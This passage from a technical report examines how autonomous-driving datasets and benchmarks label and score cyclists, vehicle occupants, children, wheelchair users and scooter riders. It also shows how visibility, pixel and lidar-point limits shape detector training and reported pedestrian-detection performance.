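Such confusion could have come from a missing or inconsistent rule for people pushing bicycles, a shortage of nighttime examples, or the small number of laser returns from someone about 100 meters away. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the NTSB's account, so Tempe isn't a proven case of harm from a labeling rule. It does show that an unstable classification can cause serious harm when other software depends on it.

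ATG later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also reran the recorded sensor data through a newer version. The NTSB reports that, in ATG's simulation, this version classed the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained other changes too, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from keeping the earlier positions.

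### A distinct class for cyclists

The League of American Bicyclists, an advocacy group, and Argo AI, a self-driving developer that closed in 2022, published six guidelines on how automated vehicles should behave around cyclists. *Autonomous Car Progress*, a thread on a Tesla owners' forum, reproduces the guidelines, and the poster adds that Waymo endorses them.

Under the first guideline, cyclists should be a distinct class because they behave differently from pedestrians and scooter users. The labeled images should also be diverse, so that a system can detect cyclists from any side and at any speed, including those on recumbent bicycles, unicycles and bicycles with trailers. Under the second guideline, motion prediction should be designed specifically for cyclists and include several possible paths for each one. Its examples of normal cyclist behavior include riding between lanes, swerving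 around an opening car door and walking a bicycle.

That last example seems to conflict with Waymo's labels, in which a person walking a bicycle is a pedestrian. The two are compatible if the vehicle's system retains the information that this pedestrian was riding a moment ago and may ride again. This requires the person's track to continue when their class changes, but the guidelines do not mention tracks.

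The lower miss rate for pedestrians in the EuroCity result on riders gives some experimental support for a separate rider class. Cyclist-specific prediction also makes sense for someone who is plainly riding, since a cyclist travels three times as fast as a walker and usually follows the lane.

The Tempe crash gives reasons to doubt that adding a class would help. ATG's software already had a bicyclist class, but expecting a bicycle in a lane to move along the lane produced a worse prediction than having no expectation at all. Each additional class also gives a detector another label that it can switch to and from as it tracks an object. These problems count less against adding the class than against letting it override what the sensors have already recorded about an object's movement.

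The guideline is also too general to determine how cyclists should be labeled. Waymo's cyclist class clearly satisfies it. The Cityscapes rider class groups cyclists with motorcyclists, and the nuScenes bicycle class groups them with parked bicycles, but engineers can recover cyclists by using the neighboring label in Cityscapes and the attribute in nuScenes. The guideline also doesn't define when a person stops being a cyclist. None of the three designs has annotators track the person throughout and record walking, riding or pushing as an attribute. This approach would suit prediction well, although annotators would still need a separate class for empty bicycles.

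The fifth guideline, that vehicles should slow down when a cyclist's intent, direction or speed is uncertain, would have been more useful in Tempe than the first. A classification that changes several times in three seconds is uncertain by any reasonable standard. The SUV nevertheless held between 44 and 45 mph until 2.5 seconds before impact, when it began to slow for a planned right turn.

### People in and on vehicles

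Waymo's annotators do not label people inside other vehicles, but they draw pedestrian boxes around people standing on top of a car or truck or on the bed of a flatbed truck. In *Mixed Signals*, a person standing on a flatbed would be part of the truck, because the truck's cuboid includes people in or on it. The research team evidently considered this rule, because it changed the vendor's default, which also includes cars on trailers, to exclude vehicles carried on trucks but still include people.

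In Cityscapes, the label for a car's driver depends on whether the roof is open or closed. Annotators include the windows in a car's outline, so they label a driver behind glass as part of the car. They label the driver of an open convertible as a rider.

It can be reasonable to leave occupants unlabeled because they are hard to see, they move with the vehicle, and the planner can already use the vehicle's box to keep clear. Labeling a worker on a flatbed as a pedestrian would also train a predictor to expect some pedestrians to move like trucks. At 30 mph, the worker is traveling about ten times as fast as the average walker in nuScenes. However, a person on an open bed can fall or jump off, and a detector trained to detect only the truck may be slow to detect someone who is suddenly in the road.

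The wording of Waymo's exception leaves several cases open. A refuse collector on the rear step of a truck is not inside it, on top of it or on a flatbed, so the general rule to label every recognizable pedestrian may apply. Someone sitting in the back of a pickup is not standing, and a pickup is not quite a flatbed. The rules also do not specify how to treat a passenger leaning out of a window, who is only partly inside the vehicle. *Mixed Signals* is easier to apply because it counts all of these people as part of the vehicle.

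People getting out of cars matter most, because they become pedestrians within a second or two, often next to moving traffic. Neither set of rules defines when an occupant becomes a pedestrian. One annotator may draw the new box when the door opens and a leg appears, while another may wait until the person is standing in the road. If most annotators wait, the person counts as background in the earlier frames, and training pushes the detector not to report someone whose leg is already in the lane.

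## Are children, wheelchair users, strollers and scooter riders separate classes, and are they scored?

Adults on foot far outnumber children, wheelchair users, babies in strollers and people on scooters in driving data. Dataset designers can give each of these smaller groups its own class, include it in a larger class, or have annotators label it but leave it out of the score.

### Definitions and boxes

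*nuScenes* and *Argoverse 2* (2023), another large driving dataset, have the finest classes for these groups, while Waymo and *Mixed Signals* have much coarser ones. The most detailed classes for mobility aids come from *PMMA*, a dataset from outside driving. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) made it by filming volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes from a fixed camera above a parking lot in Montreal.

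| Dataset | Child | Wheelchair user | Stroller | Person on a scooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | own class | own class | own class | own class, "personal mobility" |
| Waymo boxes | no class | no class | no class | pedestrian |
| Argoverse 2 | no class | own class | own class | own class, "wheeled rider"; the scooter is a "wheeled device" |
| Mixed Signals | no class | no class | in the pusher's box | personal mobility vehicle or motorcycle |
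| PMMA | no class | five classes | no class | no class |

Only nuScenes has a class for children, and the supplement to *nuScenes* gives no age or height limit for it. Scale lets customers split pedestrians into adults and children, also without a limit. *ROAD* (2021), a dataset of road events, defines a pedestrian as "a person including children", so annotators should label children, but in the same class as adults. Lidar could measure height, but any height limit would label some short adults as children and some tall twelve-year-olds as adults.

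Waymo and Scale both use one box for an adult and the child they are carrying. Scale classes the pair as "pedestrian with object" and gives a baby and a sign as examples of large objects. Vats and colleagues gave their automatic labeler a condensed version of the Waymo rule, which includes a "small child" with the pedestrian but omits the condition that the adult is holding the child. Read literally, this version would also merge a child walking beside a parent into the parent's mask.

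Rules for strollers differ more. *Mixed Signals* annotators draw a single box around the stroller and the person pushing it. Scale's menu has two conflicting entries. The "pedestrian with object" entry puts the parent and stroller in one cuboid, while the "stroller" entry puts the stroller and baby in one cuboid and the parent in another. Scale's entries also conflict on wheelchair users, who are labeled "pedestrian with object" in one and "wheelchair" in another. Waymo's rule on pushed items excludes the stroller from the parent's box, and the baby, if visible, presumably gets a pedestrian box.

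Some definitions cover the stroller but not the child in it. *Argoverse* (2019), the predecessor of Argoverse 2, defines a stroller as a push-cart "meant to hold a baby or toddler" and a pedestrian as anyone who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle. A baby in a stroller is therefore a pedestrian only if the stroller does not count as a vehicle.

In *PMMA*, when one person pushes another in a wheelchair, the annotators draw one box around the pair, another around the pusher, and a third around the seated person with the wheelchair. Users of the data can then choose which boxes to keep.

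Waymo's labeling specification counts scooter riders as pedestrians and includes the kick scooter in the box. The rules that Vats and colleagues quote also count skateboarders as pedestrians. A woman who steps off her scooter and walks away therefore stays a pedestrian, whereas in nuScenes she would change from personal mobility to adult. *InfraParis* (2023), a set of labeled street images from the Paris region, defines a rider as a human "employing a device to traverse a distance", which covers scooter riders and, taken literally, wheelchair users.

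The *Mixed Signals* documents are inconsistent about scooters, as they are about mopeds. The published definitions classify electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways as personal mobility vehicles, but the annotators' form lists scooters under motorcycles. Neither mentions wheelchairs, and a wheelchair user does not fit the definition of a pedestrian as someone "traveling on foot".

### How nuScenes drops wheelchairs and strollers

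*NuScenes Dataset*, a third-party data card that reproduces the official table, lists the box counts for nuScenes. These counts are combined below with the class mapping from the nuScenes supplement, where "void" means the benchmark discards the class.

| nuScenes class | Boxes | Class in the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | pedestrian |
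| Child | 2,066 | pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | void |
| Police officer | 727 | pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | void |
| Personal mobility | 395 | void |

There are about 100 adult boxes for every child box and 400 for every wheelchair box. At two labeled frames per second, one person can account for 40 boxes in a 20-second scene, so the 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 people.

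The nuScenes team says it merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations because some had only a handful. This is a sensible reason not to score wheelchairs as a separate class, since an average precision computed from a few people would be mostly noise. It does not explain why wheelchair users are void rather than pedestrians. Police officers have fewer boxes than strollers, yet they stay in the benchmark because the team judged them similar to other pedestrians. In the dataset's hierarchy, wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility are subclasses of "human.pedestrian", like adults and children. The team also did not apply the threshold consistently, since objects that people push or pull are void despite having 24,605 boxes.

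The team does not explain why it didn't merge them into the pedestrian class, and the decision appears only as three entries in a table. It may have had a good reason. A stroller has a different shape from a walking adult, and a rider on an electric scooter moves faster, so including them could make the pedestrian class less distinct.

The mapping affects training as well as scoring. Engineers who train on the ten benchmark classes normally treat everything else, including wheelchair users, as background, just as they would an unlabeled mannequin. The supplement mentions a scoring exemption only for bicycle racks, so a correct-looking "pedestrian" detection on a wheelchair user presumably counts as a false alarm, unless the scoring code matches it to a nearby pedestrian, such as the person pushing the wheelchair.

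A detector with a perfect pedestrian score has found all the adults, children, construction workers and police officers that the benchmark counts, but it may have missed every wheelchair user, stroller and scooter rider. A detector that confidently reported them as pedestrians could not get a perfect score. Scooter riders count as pedestrians only after they step off the scooter.

A perfect score on the merged "pedestrian" class is only weak evidence that a detector finds children. If a test set contained 30 different children and the detector found them all, its true miss rate for similar children could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. An imperfect score is even weaker evidence. Children make up 0.9% of the boxes in the merged class, so a detector that missed all of them could still find 99.1% of "pedestrians".

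Even people who document the dataset can overlook these classes. Whoever filled in the data card marked age as "not annotated" and described wheelchairs as "not explicitly categorized", although the card's table has counts for children and wheelchairs.

### How reliably people can label age and mobility aids

In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six existing datasets by age, sex, skin tone, group membership and means of transport. They excluded anyone whose bounding box covered less than 6,000 pixels, which is about 55 by 110 pixels for a box twice as tall as it is wide.

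Five annotators first met to look at the same projected images. They wrote their answers on paper, compared them, and discussed the differences until they reached a consensus, which the team added to its written guidelines. All five then labeled the same sample of more than 5,000 people. Each remaining person had only one annotator.

Under the guidelines, annotators choose "kid" only for someone who is small and clearly distinguishable as a child, up to about 12 years old. They label anyone unclear "unknown". In the results, however, the team describes kids as under 14. Nobody can see the difference between 12 and 14 in a street image, but the discrepancy shows that the definition of a child is loose even in a careful study.

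The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the observed agreement between pairs of annotators and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. For age, *P* was 94.7% and *P*ₑ was 90.9%, so κ was 0.42. For means of transport, *P* was 95.0% but *P*ₑ was only 68.8%, so κ was 0.84. Nearly everyone in the images is an adult, so annotators who wrote "adult" every time would agree almost perfectly even if they could not recognize a child.

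The raw counts also suggest a problem, which matters because kappa can be low for rare classes even when annotators mostly agree. For 50 people in the shared sample, some annotators chose "adult" and others "kid", with nobody choosing "unknown". At the rate found in the full data, the sample would contain only about 60 children, so there were nearly as many of these disagreements as children.

| Dataset | Child | Age unknown | Wheelchair | Personal mobility device |
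|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.71% | 4.13% | 0% | 0% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 0.32% | 1.40% | 0% | 0.12% |
| CityPersons | 2.34% | 5.85% | 0.05% | 0.28% |
| EuroCity Persons | 1.32% | 3.20% | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| BDD100K | 0.94% | 3.64% | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| nuImages | 0.95% | 2.72% | 0.04% | 0.44% |

Tsinghua-Daimler consists mainly of cyclists in Beijing, which may explain its low share of children. In every dataset, more people have an unknown age than are labeled as children. In nuImages, wheelchair users account for about 10 of some 25,000 boxes.

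The minimum box size probably lowers the share of children, because a child 1.1 meters tall must be about a third closer to the camera than a 1.7-meter adult to fill a box of the same area.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, counted more children in images from three of the same collections. In CityPersons, children made up 4.9% of the people whose age they labeled, compared with 2.3% in the Commission researchers' study. In BDD100K, the shares were 2.9% and 0.9%. The two teams used different images, and Li and colleagues included people as small as 50 pixels tall. Their annotators chose between "child" and "adult" by physical appearance, and an arbitrator settled disagreements, whereas the other team's annotators could also choose "unknown". The gap shows that a dataset's share of children depends partly on the instructions for counting them.

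### Tests of whether detectors miss these groups more often

The newest results, from *PMMA*, are for mobility aids. Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors on nine classes and measured average precision, averaged over several thresholds for how much the detected and labeled boxes must overlap. YOLOX, which had the best overall result, scored as follows.

| Class | Average precision |
|---|---|
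| Two people with a wheelchair, as a group | 74.4% |
| Person in a self-propelled wheelchair | 72.2% |
| Person resting with a walker | 53.9% |
| Pedestrian without an aid | 44.1% |
| Person walking with a walker | 34.4% |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3% |
| Cane user | 8.8% |

Wheelchair users were easier to detect than people without any aid. A wheelchair has a distinctive shape, and the detectors had thousands of examples of it, so rarity in the training data seems a likelier obstacle to detecting wheelchair users than anything about the users themselves. No detector exceeded 14.0% on cane users. The detectors often confused them with pedestrians without an aid, probably because a cane is so thin.

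The detectors may still have detected cane users as people. If a detector labels a cane user as an ordinary pedestrian, the benchmark counts a missed cane user and a false pedestrian, even though a vehicle would still have detected someone there. If Liu and colleagues had merged the classes, most of this error would have disappeared from the score.

The results may not carry over to the road. The volunteers were graduate students who didn't need mobility aids and used three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes between them. People who use wheelchairs every day have a much wider range of postures and equipment. The camera was on a 4-meter pole, and part of the test data came from the same recording session as part of the training data.

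*Argoverse 2* is closer to road conditions because its data come from vehicles in traffic. Its benchmark scores 26 classes, including wheelchairs, strollers and wheeled devices. The paper reports that strong baseline detectors performed poorly on these three "despite significant amounts of training data", which suggests that more examples alone may not solve the problem. It also shows that benchmark developers can include such classes and publish the poor results.

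*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier research showing that detectors miss children more often than adults, while it tested eight detectors for differences by pose, such as leg position and body orientation. Li and colleagues give the most detailed figures on children. They ran eight existing detectors on images of 19,524 adults and 591 children from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. The people were all at least 50 pixels tall and hidden slightly or not at all.

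| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

They split the EuroCity images by day and night, which made four test sets. The difference between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set. The average gap was 22 percentage points by day and 25 at night, when the detectors missed 63% of children. The night figure is based on only about 70 children. The miss rates don't include false alarms, so they don't show which detector is best. But each row compares adults and children using the same detector with the same settings.

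The authors think small boxes are a likely cause. They found that undetected people and children both tend to have smaller boxes, though this isn't the same as comparing children and adults of equal size in the image. Children also have fewer lidar points in nuScenes. Dividing the labeled points by the number of boxes gives 4.7 points per child and 10.4 per adult, although some of that difference could come from distance.

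An older study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found a smaller gap. Miss rates were higher for children in 82% of the methods tested and in all 24 of the best ones. The paper gives the average difference as "0.04 percentage points", which presumably means 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 percentage points. The author suggested that the best methods may have overfitted to data that contained mostly adults, partly because children are at school when the recording cars are out. Children also run, play and bend down more than adults.

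Counting children as pedestrians is not enough to make detectors find them as often as adults, since these datasets already put both in the same class. A merged class also makes the gap hard to see in the overall miss rate. In the data from Li and colleagues, lowering the average miss rate for children to that for adults would reduce the overall rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Fine classes, coarse classes and attributes

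Scoring a rare group as its own class gives engineers a reason to care about it. If wheelchair users are one of 26 classes that a benchmark averages equally, a detector that finds none of them loses up to 3.8 points. If nuScenes merged its wheelchair users into the pedestrian class, they would make up 0.2% of that class, and missing them all would lower the ten-class average by roughly 0.02 points.

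Fine classes can also help prediction. An electric scooter at 6 meters per second covers 12 meters in two seconds, while a typical nuScenes pedestrian covers 2.6. A child may run into the road without looking, so a planner can leave more room when the detector labels a pedestrian as a child. How much this helps depends on how often the detector gets the age right, and people also find age hard to judge.

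The strongest reasons for coarse classes are practical. A detector learns a rare class poorly when it has few examples. It may also switch between similar classes from frame to frame, as the software did in Tempe, and a distinction that unstable is of little use to a vehicle. *PMMA* suggests how common switching could be. On one test video, YOLOX and the ByteTrack tracker produced 451 tracks. Of these, 401 appear in the results for pedestrians without an aid and 399 in the results for cane users. If both results refer to the same set of tracks, at least 349 tracks contained both classes.

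Labeling rules can also break tracks. Scale's annotators end a track and start a new one whenever an object's class changes, so a child who hops on and off a skateboard may appear in the training data as several people, each tracked only briefly.

Attributes avoid most of these problems. Scale's menu for camera images already lists "adult" and "child" as attributes of a pedestrian. Wheelchairs and scooters could be handled the same way, so that everyone in the road belongs to a single class for people, with attributes for age and mobility aid that can each be marked "unknown". A detector that mistook a child for an adult would get the attribute wrong but still get credit for finding a person. If the age label changed from frame to frame, the class would stay the same and the track would continue.

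An attribute affects a benchmark only if someone reports results for it. Li and colleagues had to label ages by hand to measure the gap, but the nuScenes labels already distinguish children from adults. Anyone could train a detector on the merged pedestrian class and compute its miss rate separately for children on the public validation scenes. For wheelchair users, the class mapping would have to change first, because a detector trained to treat them as background is unlikely to find them.

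## How visible must an object be before it is labeled?

A child who counts as a pedestrian under a dataset's rules may still be excluded from the data when she is far away or mostly hidden behind a parked car. Datasets set the limit by her height in the image, the share of her that is hidden, her distance, or the number of laser pulses that hit her. What a detector learns from such a limit depends on whether the annotators, the training code or the scoring code applies it.

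### Unlabeled, unscored or hard

A man standing at the roadside 60 meters ahead may be small in the image but still visible. If annotators must skip people that small, he counts as background in both training and scoring, just like an unlabeled mannequin. Waymo's rule on doubtful figures presumably has the same effect on some distant people.

Annotators may instead label him while the benchmark leaves him out of the score. What the detector learns then depends on the training code. Engineers can train on his label, exempt him from the loss, or delete the label, which makes him background again. In *Far3Det*, a study of detection beyond 50 meters, Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues (2022) lowered their training software's default minimum from five lidar points per box to one. Such a setting can discard annotators' labels without appearing in any labeling instructions.

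If a benchmark leaves a person out of the score by deleting only their label, a detection of that person counts as a false positive. In KITTI, however, detections in "don't care" areas or below the minimum size are not false positives, according to *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the benchmark's own page. Waymo does something similar for its no-label zones, such as the opposite side of a highway, but users must tell the scoring code which of their detections overlap one.

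In a harder tier, the man counts as a person in both training and scoring, but results for people like him appear separately, where readers may overlook them. Fong and colleagues complain that most papers using KITTI compare results only for cars of medium difficulty, and so ignore much of the dataset. They gave nuScenes a single leaderboard for each task for this reason, and kept breakdowns by distance out of the default view. This prevents researchers from choosing a flattering tier, but makes poor results on distant people easier to miss.

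### The limits in six benchmarks

The table gives the limits for scoring pedestrians. A dash means that the benchmark has no fixed limit of that kind.

| Benchmark and tier | Minimum height | Most that may be hidden or outside the image | Maximum range | Minimum returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Pedestrians, "reasonable" | 50 pixels | 35% hidden | – | no lidar |
| CityPersons, "reasonable" | 50 pixels | 35% hidden | – | no lidar |
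| KITTI, easy | 40 pixels | none hidden, 15% outside | – | – |
| KITTI, moderate | 25 pixels | "partly occluded", 30% outside | – | – |
| KITTI, hard | 25 pixels | "difficult to see", 50% outside | – | – |
| nuScenes | – | – | 40 m | 1 lidar or radar point |
| Waymo, Level 1 | – | not marked hard by the annotator | 75 m | 6 lidar points |
| Waymo, Level 2 | – | – | 75 m | 1 lidar point |
| Argoverse 2 | – | – | 150 m | 1 lidar point |

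Caltech Pedestrians is an American collection of dashboard video and an early standard for pedestrian detectors. In *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), Dollár, Wojek and colleagues tested sixteen detectors and found their performance disappointing on small and partly hidden people. The dataset's "reasonable" subset leaves these people out, and many later papers report results for that subset first.

Software can check limits based on pixel or lidar point counts, but an annotator decides whether someone is "difficult to see" in KITTI or "hard" in Waymo. The rule on unclear objects in the 2025 dataset *Mixed Signals* also relies on judgment. Annotators can easily disagree in such cases, for example about a gray shape under a tree.

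Waymo's tiers are cumulative, so Level 2, the harder tier, includes everyone in Level 1. The scoring first ignores every 3D label without a lidar point (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*), so even Level 2 omits people whom the lidar missed completely.

*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still uses the nuScenes limits of 50 meters for vehicles, 40 for pedestrians and two-wheelers, and 30 for traffic cones and barriers. It reports roughly 122,000 objects within these ranges in the validation scenes. Gupta and colleagues count 187,528 labeled boxes in the same scenes, which suggests that about a third of the boxes do not affect the score.

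### From pixels to meters

A height limit in pixels is also a distance limit. For a camera with focal length *f*, measured in pixels, a person of height *H* at distance *Z* has an image height of *h* = *fH*/*Z*, so

*Z* = *fH* / *h*

A car traveling at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, stops in a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). With a reaction time of 1 second and deceleration of 7 meters per second squared, that is about 28 meters at 50 km/h and 83 meters at 100 km/h. The table below uses a focal length *f* of 1,200 pixels, close to that of the nuScenes front camera, for an adult 1.7 meters tall and a child 1.1 meters tall. It also gives the highest speed from which the car could stop within each distance.

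| Height limit | Adult | Speed | Child | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 204 m | 169 km/h | 132 m | 132 km/h |
| 25 pixels | 82 m | 99 km/h | 53 m | 76 km/h |
| 40 pixels | 51 m | 74 km/h | 33 m | 56 km/h |
| 50 pixels | 41 m | 64 km/h | 26 m | 48 km/h |

When the same minimum pixel height applies to adults and children, children stay unlabeled for longer as a car approaches, whatever its speed. With a 50-pixel limit, a car traveling at 50 km/h is already too close to stop by the time a child appears tall enough in the image to be labeled. With a 25-pixel limit, the car can still stop in time at almost 100 km/h for an adult, but only at up to 76 km/h for a child.

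The calculation assumes an upright person on a flat road and a car that brakes fully after one second. Software may react faster, and a wet road would lengthen the braking distance. A detector may also find people who appear smaller in the image than those counted in its benchmark score, especially if it was trained on them. The table gives the distance beyond which a good benchmark result is no longer evidence that the car could stop.

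The same pixel limit also includes people farther away when the camera has a longer focal length. On the Caltech camera, with a focal length of about 1,000 pixels, an adult is 50 pixels tall at 34 meters. On the Cityscapes camera used for CityPersons, with a focal length of about 2,260 pixels, an adult is that tall at 77 meters. Two "reasonable" subsets with identical limits can therefore cover very different stretches of road. KITTI's focal length is only about 720 pixels, so a child is tall enough for the easy tier only within 20 meters and for the moderate tier only within 32.

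Range limits can exclude people who appear quite large in the image. At the 40-meter limit in nuScenes, an adult is about 51 pixels tall, which is tall enough for the "reasonable" subset of Caltech or CityPersons if nothing hides them. A car that detects nobody beyond that distance can stop in time only if it is traveling at about 64 km/h or less.

Waymo's published lidar data ends at 75 meters. The image width and field of view that Sun and colleagues give imply a focal length of about 2,040 pixels for the front camera, so an adult at that distance is still about 46 pixels tall in the image. Waymo's annotators labeled everything visible in the camera images independently of the lidar. A pedestrian at 80 meters can therefore have a box in the camera image but no 3D box in the lidar data, in which case a detector trained on the 3D boxes is trained to treat her as background, even though the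 camera labels mark her as a pedestrian.

### From laser returns to meters

A limit on lidar points also becomes stricter with distance, but faster, because the beams spread out both vertically and horizontally. If neighboring beams are separated by angles α and β, in radians, a person of height *H* and width *W* returns on average

*N* = *HW* / (*Z*²αβ)

points. The lidar in *nuScenes* has 32 beams, about 1.33° apart, and takes a measurement roughly every 0.33° as it turns. The child in this table is 0.35 meters wide and the adult 0.5 meters.

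| Distance | Points on an adult | Points on a child |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 10 | 4.6 |
| 40 m | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 50 m | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 80 m | 1.0 | 0.45 |

This estimate treats people as flat, unobstructed rectangles facing the sensor and assumes that every pulse returns. Dark clothing and rain reduce the point count, while combining several lidar sweeps, as most nuScenes detectors do, increases it. The ratio of child to adult points is still realistic, since it matches the average point counts in the nuScenes labels.

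The number of points also varies by chance around these averages. At 80 meters, the beams are 1.86 meters apart vertically, more than an adult's height, so about one adult in twelve stands between two beams and returns nothing. The child has about a 55% chance of returning nothing in a single turn. The vertical gaps exceed the child's height beyond 47 meters and the adult's beyond 73 meters. Past those distances, whether each meets a one-point rule depends partly on where the beams fall.

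Waymo's main lidar is much denser, with 64 beams and 2,650 measurements per turn. The same formula gives about 12 points for a fully visible adult at 75 meters and about 5 for the child. Distance alone will therefore rarely put an adult in Level 2, but it can put a fully visible child there near the edge of the range. On the nuScenes lidar, a five-point limit would affect adults beyond about 36 meters and children beyond about 24, so a point count, like a pixel count, can't be interpreted without knowing the sensor.

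### The one-point rule in nuScenes

Descriptions of the nuScenes rule differ. In the original paper, annotators label an object if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it. Fong and colleagues say the team later discards boxes without these points because the objects are probably hidden or too far away. But Caesar and colleagues list as a known issue that "a small number" of released boxes cover temporarily hidden objects, and say the benchmarks filter out boxes without points for this reason.

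Gupta and colleagues found no lidar points in 147,702 training boxes, or 15.6%, and in almost half of the boxes for objects beyond 50 meters. The benchmark's filter may remove a somewhat smaller share, because it keeps boxes that contain radar points. Combining ten turns of the lidar reduces the share of boxes without lidar points to 10.0%.

Annotators could make these labels because they had data from more than one moment and more than one sensor. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and comes out again, the labeling software can fill in her boxes between the two sightings. For distant vehicles, annotators took the sideways position and size from the camera and the distance from radar. Radar rarely showed a vehicle's length, so they used the typical length for its type.

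The filter removes any object without lidar points. This includes pedestrians no sensor can detect, such as one behind a van, but it may also include a pedestrian in plain view of the camera who stands between two lidar beams. Gupta and colleagues separated these cases by projecting boxes and lidar points into the images. They treated an object as hidden if its box overlapped heavily with another box at least 5 meters nearer, or if there were lidar points at least 10 meters in front of it. By this test, about a third of the boxes without lidar points, or 5.4% of all labels, were not hidden.

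The scoring code removes these labels but does not remove detections for lack of points. If a camera-based detector correctly finds the second pedestrian, the code therefore counts the detection as a false alarm. Beyond the range limit, the code removes both labels and detections, so a detector is not penalized for finding someone at 45 meters.

The rule can also work against camera-based detectors in the opposite way. The roof-mounted lidar may detect the top of someone's head over a parked car that blocks the cameras, and at night it measures people whom the cameras barely register. Because one lidar point is enough for the label to count, a camera-only detector can be marked as missing someone who appears in none of its images. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty is unfair and results from designing the labels around lidar and radar.

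Every nuScenes box has a visibility level, which the nuScenes tutorial defines as the share of the object's pixels visible across the six cameras, grouped into four bins. The lowest bin runs from 0% to 40%, so it includes both people no camera can see and people whose head and shoulders are in view. Dropping this bin to avoid penalizing camera-based detectors for missing people no camera can see also removes people they should detect.

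According to the *nuScenes* supplement, the nuScenes team trained its camera-based baseline only on objects that were at least 40% visible, but trained its lidar baseline on every object with one or more lidar points. The benchmark scored both on the same labels, so the camera-based detector had to find people who were presumably part of the background in its training data.

### What happens when the limits change

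Sun and colleagues published a lidar detector's 3D average precision for pedestrians at both Waymo levels, which shows the effect of the limit with everything else held constant.

| Distance | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 m | 71.3% | 68.6% |
| 30 to 50 m | 60.1% | 55.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 47.0% | 37.9% |

Adding the harder pedestrians lowers the score by 2.7 points nearby and 9.1 points far away. Level 2 also includes all the easier pedestrians, so the second column understates how badly the detector does on the hard ones. The fall from 47.0% to 37.9% is about what we would see if a fifth of the distant pedestrians were hard and the detector found none of them. It could equally occur if more of them were hard and the detector found some, in which case a partly hidden pedestrian would have a better chance of being detected.

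Gupta and colleagues scored people whom the nuScenes benchmark excludes by extending the range to 80 meters. To find validation scenes with reliable distant labels, they checked 20 frames from each of the 150 scenes and rejected a scene if any frame was missing more than two such labels. Only 38 scenes remained. On these, a lidar detector's average precision for pedestrians between 50 and 80 meters away was 16.9%, compared with 13.4% on the full set. Some of the difference may come from easier scenes, but in samples they inspected, the team also saw correct detections of distant objects that annotators had never labeled.

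They then put back the objects that had no lidar points but were not hidden. The next table gives average precision for pedestrians on the selected scenes. The matching tolerance grows with distance, from zero at the car to 4 meters for objects 50 meters away.

| Detector | Sensors | 0 to 50 m | 50 to 80 m | 50 to 80 m, objects put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | lidar | 92.9% | 17.4% | 11.2% |
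| FCOS3D | camera | 42.7% | 16.6% | 11.7% |
| MVP | both | 96.1% | 58.9% | 44.2% |

Within 50 meters, the lidar detector looks more than twice as good as the camera detector. Between 50 and 80 meters they are nearly equal, and with the missing people restored the camera detector is slightly ahead, though by too little to mean much by itself. The change from the first column to the second is large, but an engineer choosing sensors from the official score would not see it, because that score ends at 40 meters for pedestrians.

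The camera detector also lost nearly a third of its score when the objects were put back, so these people are hard to detect even with the sensor that captures them. Retraining with the extra labels brought little improvement, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the small number they added, at most 5% of the total. A person without any lidar points also gives a lidar-only detector almost nothing to learn from. Changing how detectors are scored can reveal this weakness, but correcting it may require a different sensor.

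A test in the nuScenes supplement shows how much a rule about which objects count can also raise a score. The lidar baseline's average precision on bicycles rose from 1% to 30% when the team counted only those on mapped roads and sidewalks, which suggests that the other bicycles were mostly parked and partly hidden. Both figures are valid, but the higher one is probably more relevant to driving. Argoverse 2 similarly scores only objects on or within 5 meters of the drivable area. That margin matters for pedestrians because a child in a front garden is off the road and the sidewalk but can reach both in a couple of seconds.

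Very few papers vary the limits like this. *ALIGN* (2025), which presents a method for detecting partly hidden objects, comes close by breaking down its nuScenes results by visibility level. The labels needed for such a breakdown have been public since 2019.

### Whether the limits are justified

Labels for barely visible people are often poor. If a pedestrian passes behind a van and her box is interpolated, its position is a guess, and a benchmark that requires accuracy within half a meter would score detectors against that guess. Radar introduces other errors; Fong and colleagues report that false echoes from windows and wet roads often confused non-expert annotators. Poor labels also harm training, as the EuroCity experiments with false boxes showed. A detector trained to report people behind solid objects may learn to report people wherever there is a van.

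Cost also affects which objects get labeled. Distant and half-hidden objects take the longest because annotators have to compare frames and sensors to place them, and a vendor who labels all of them will have less time for the people nearby. Checking the labels adds to the cost. Gupta and colleagues considered it too expensive to inspect individual labels even for the validation scenes, and checking scene by scene reduced the work by a factor of about 40.

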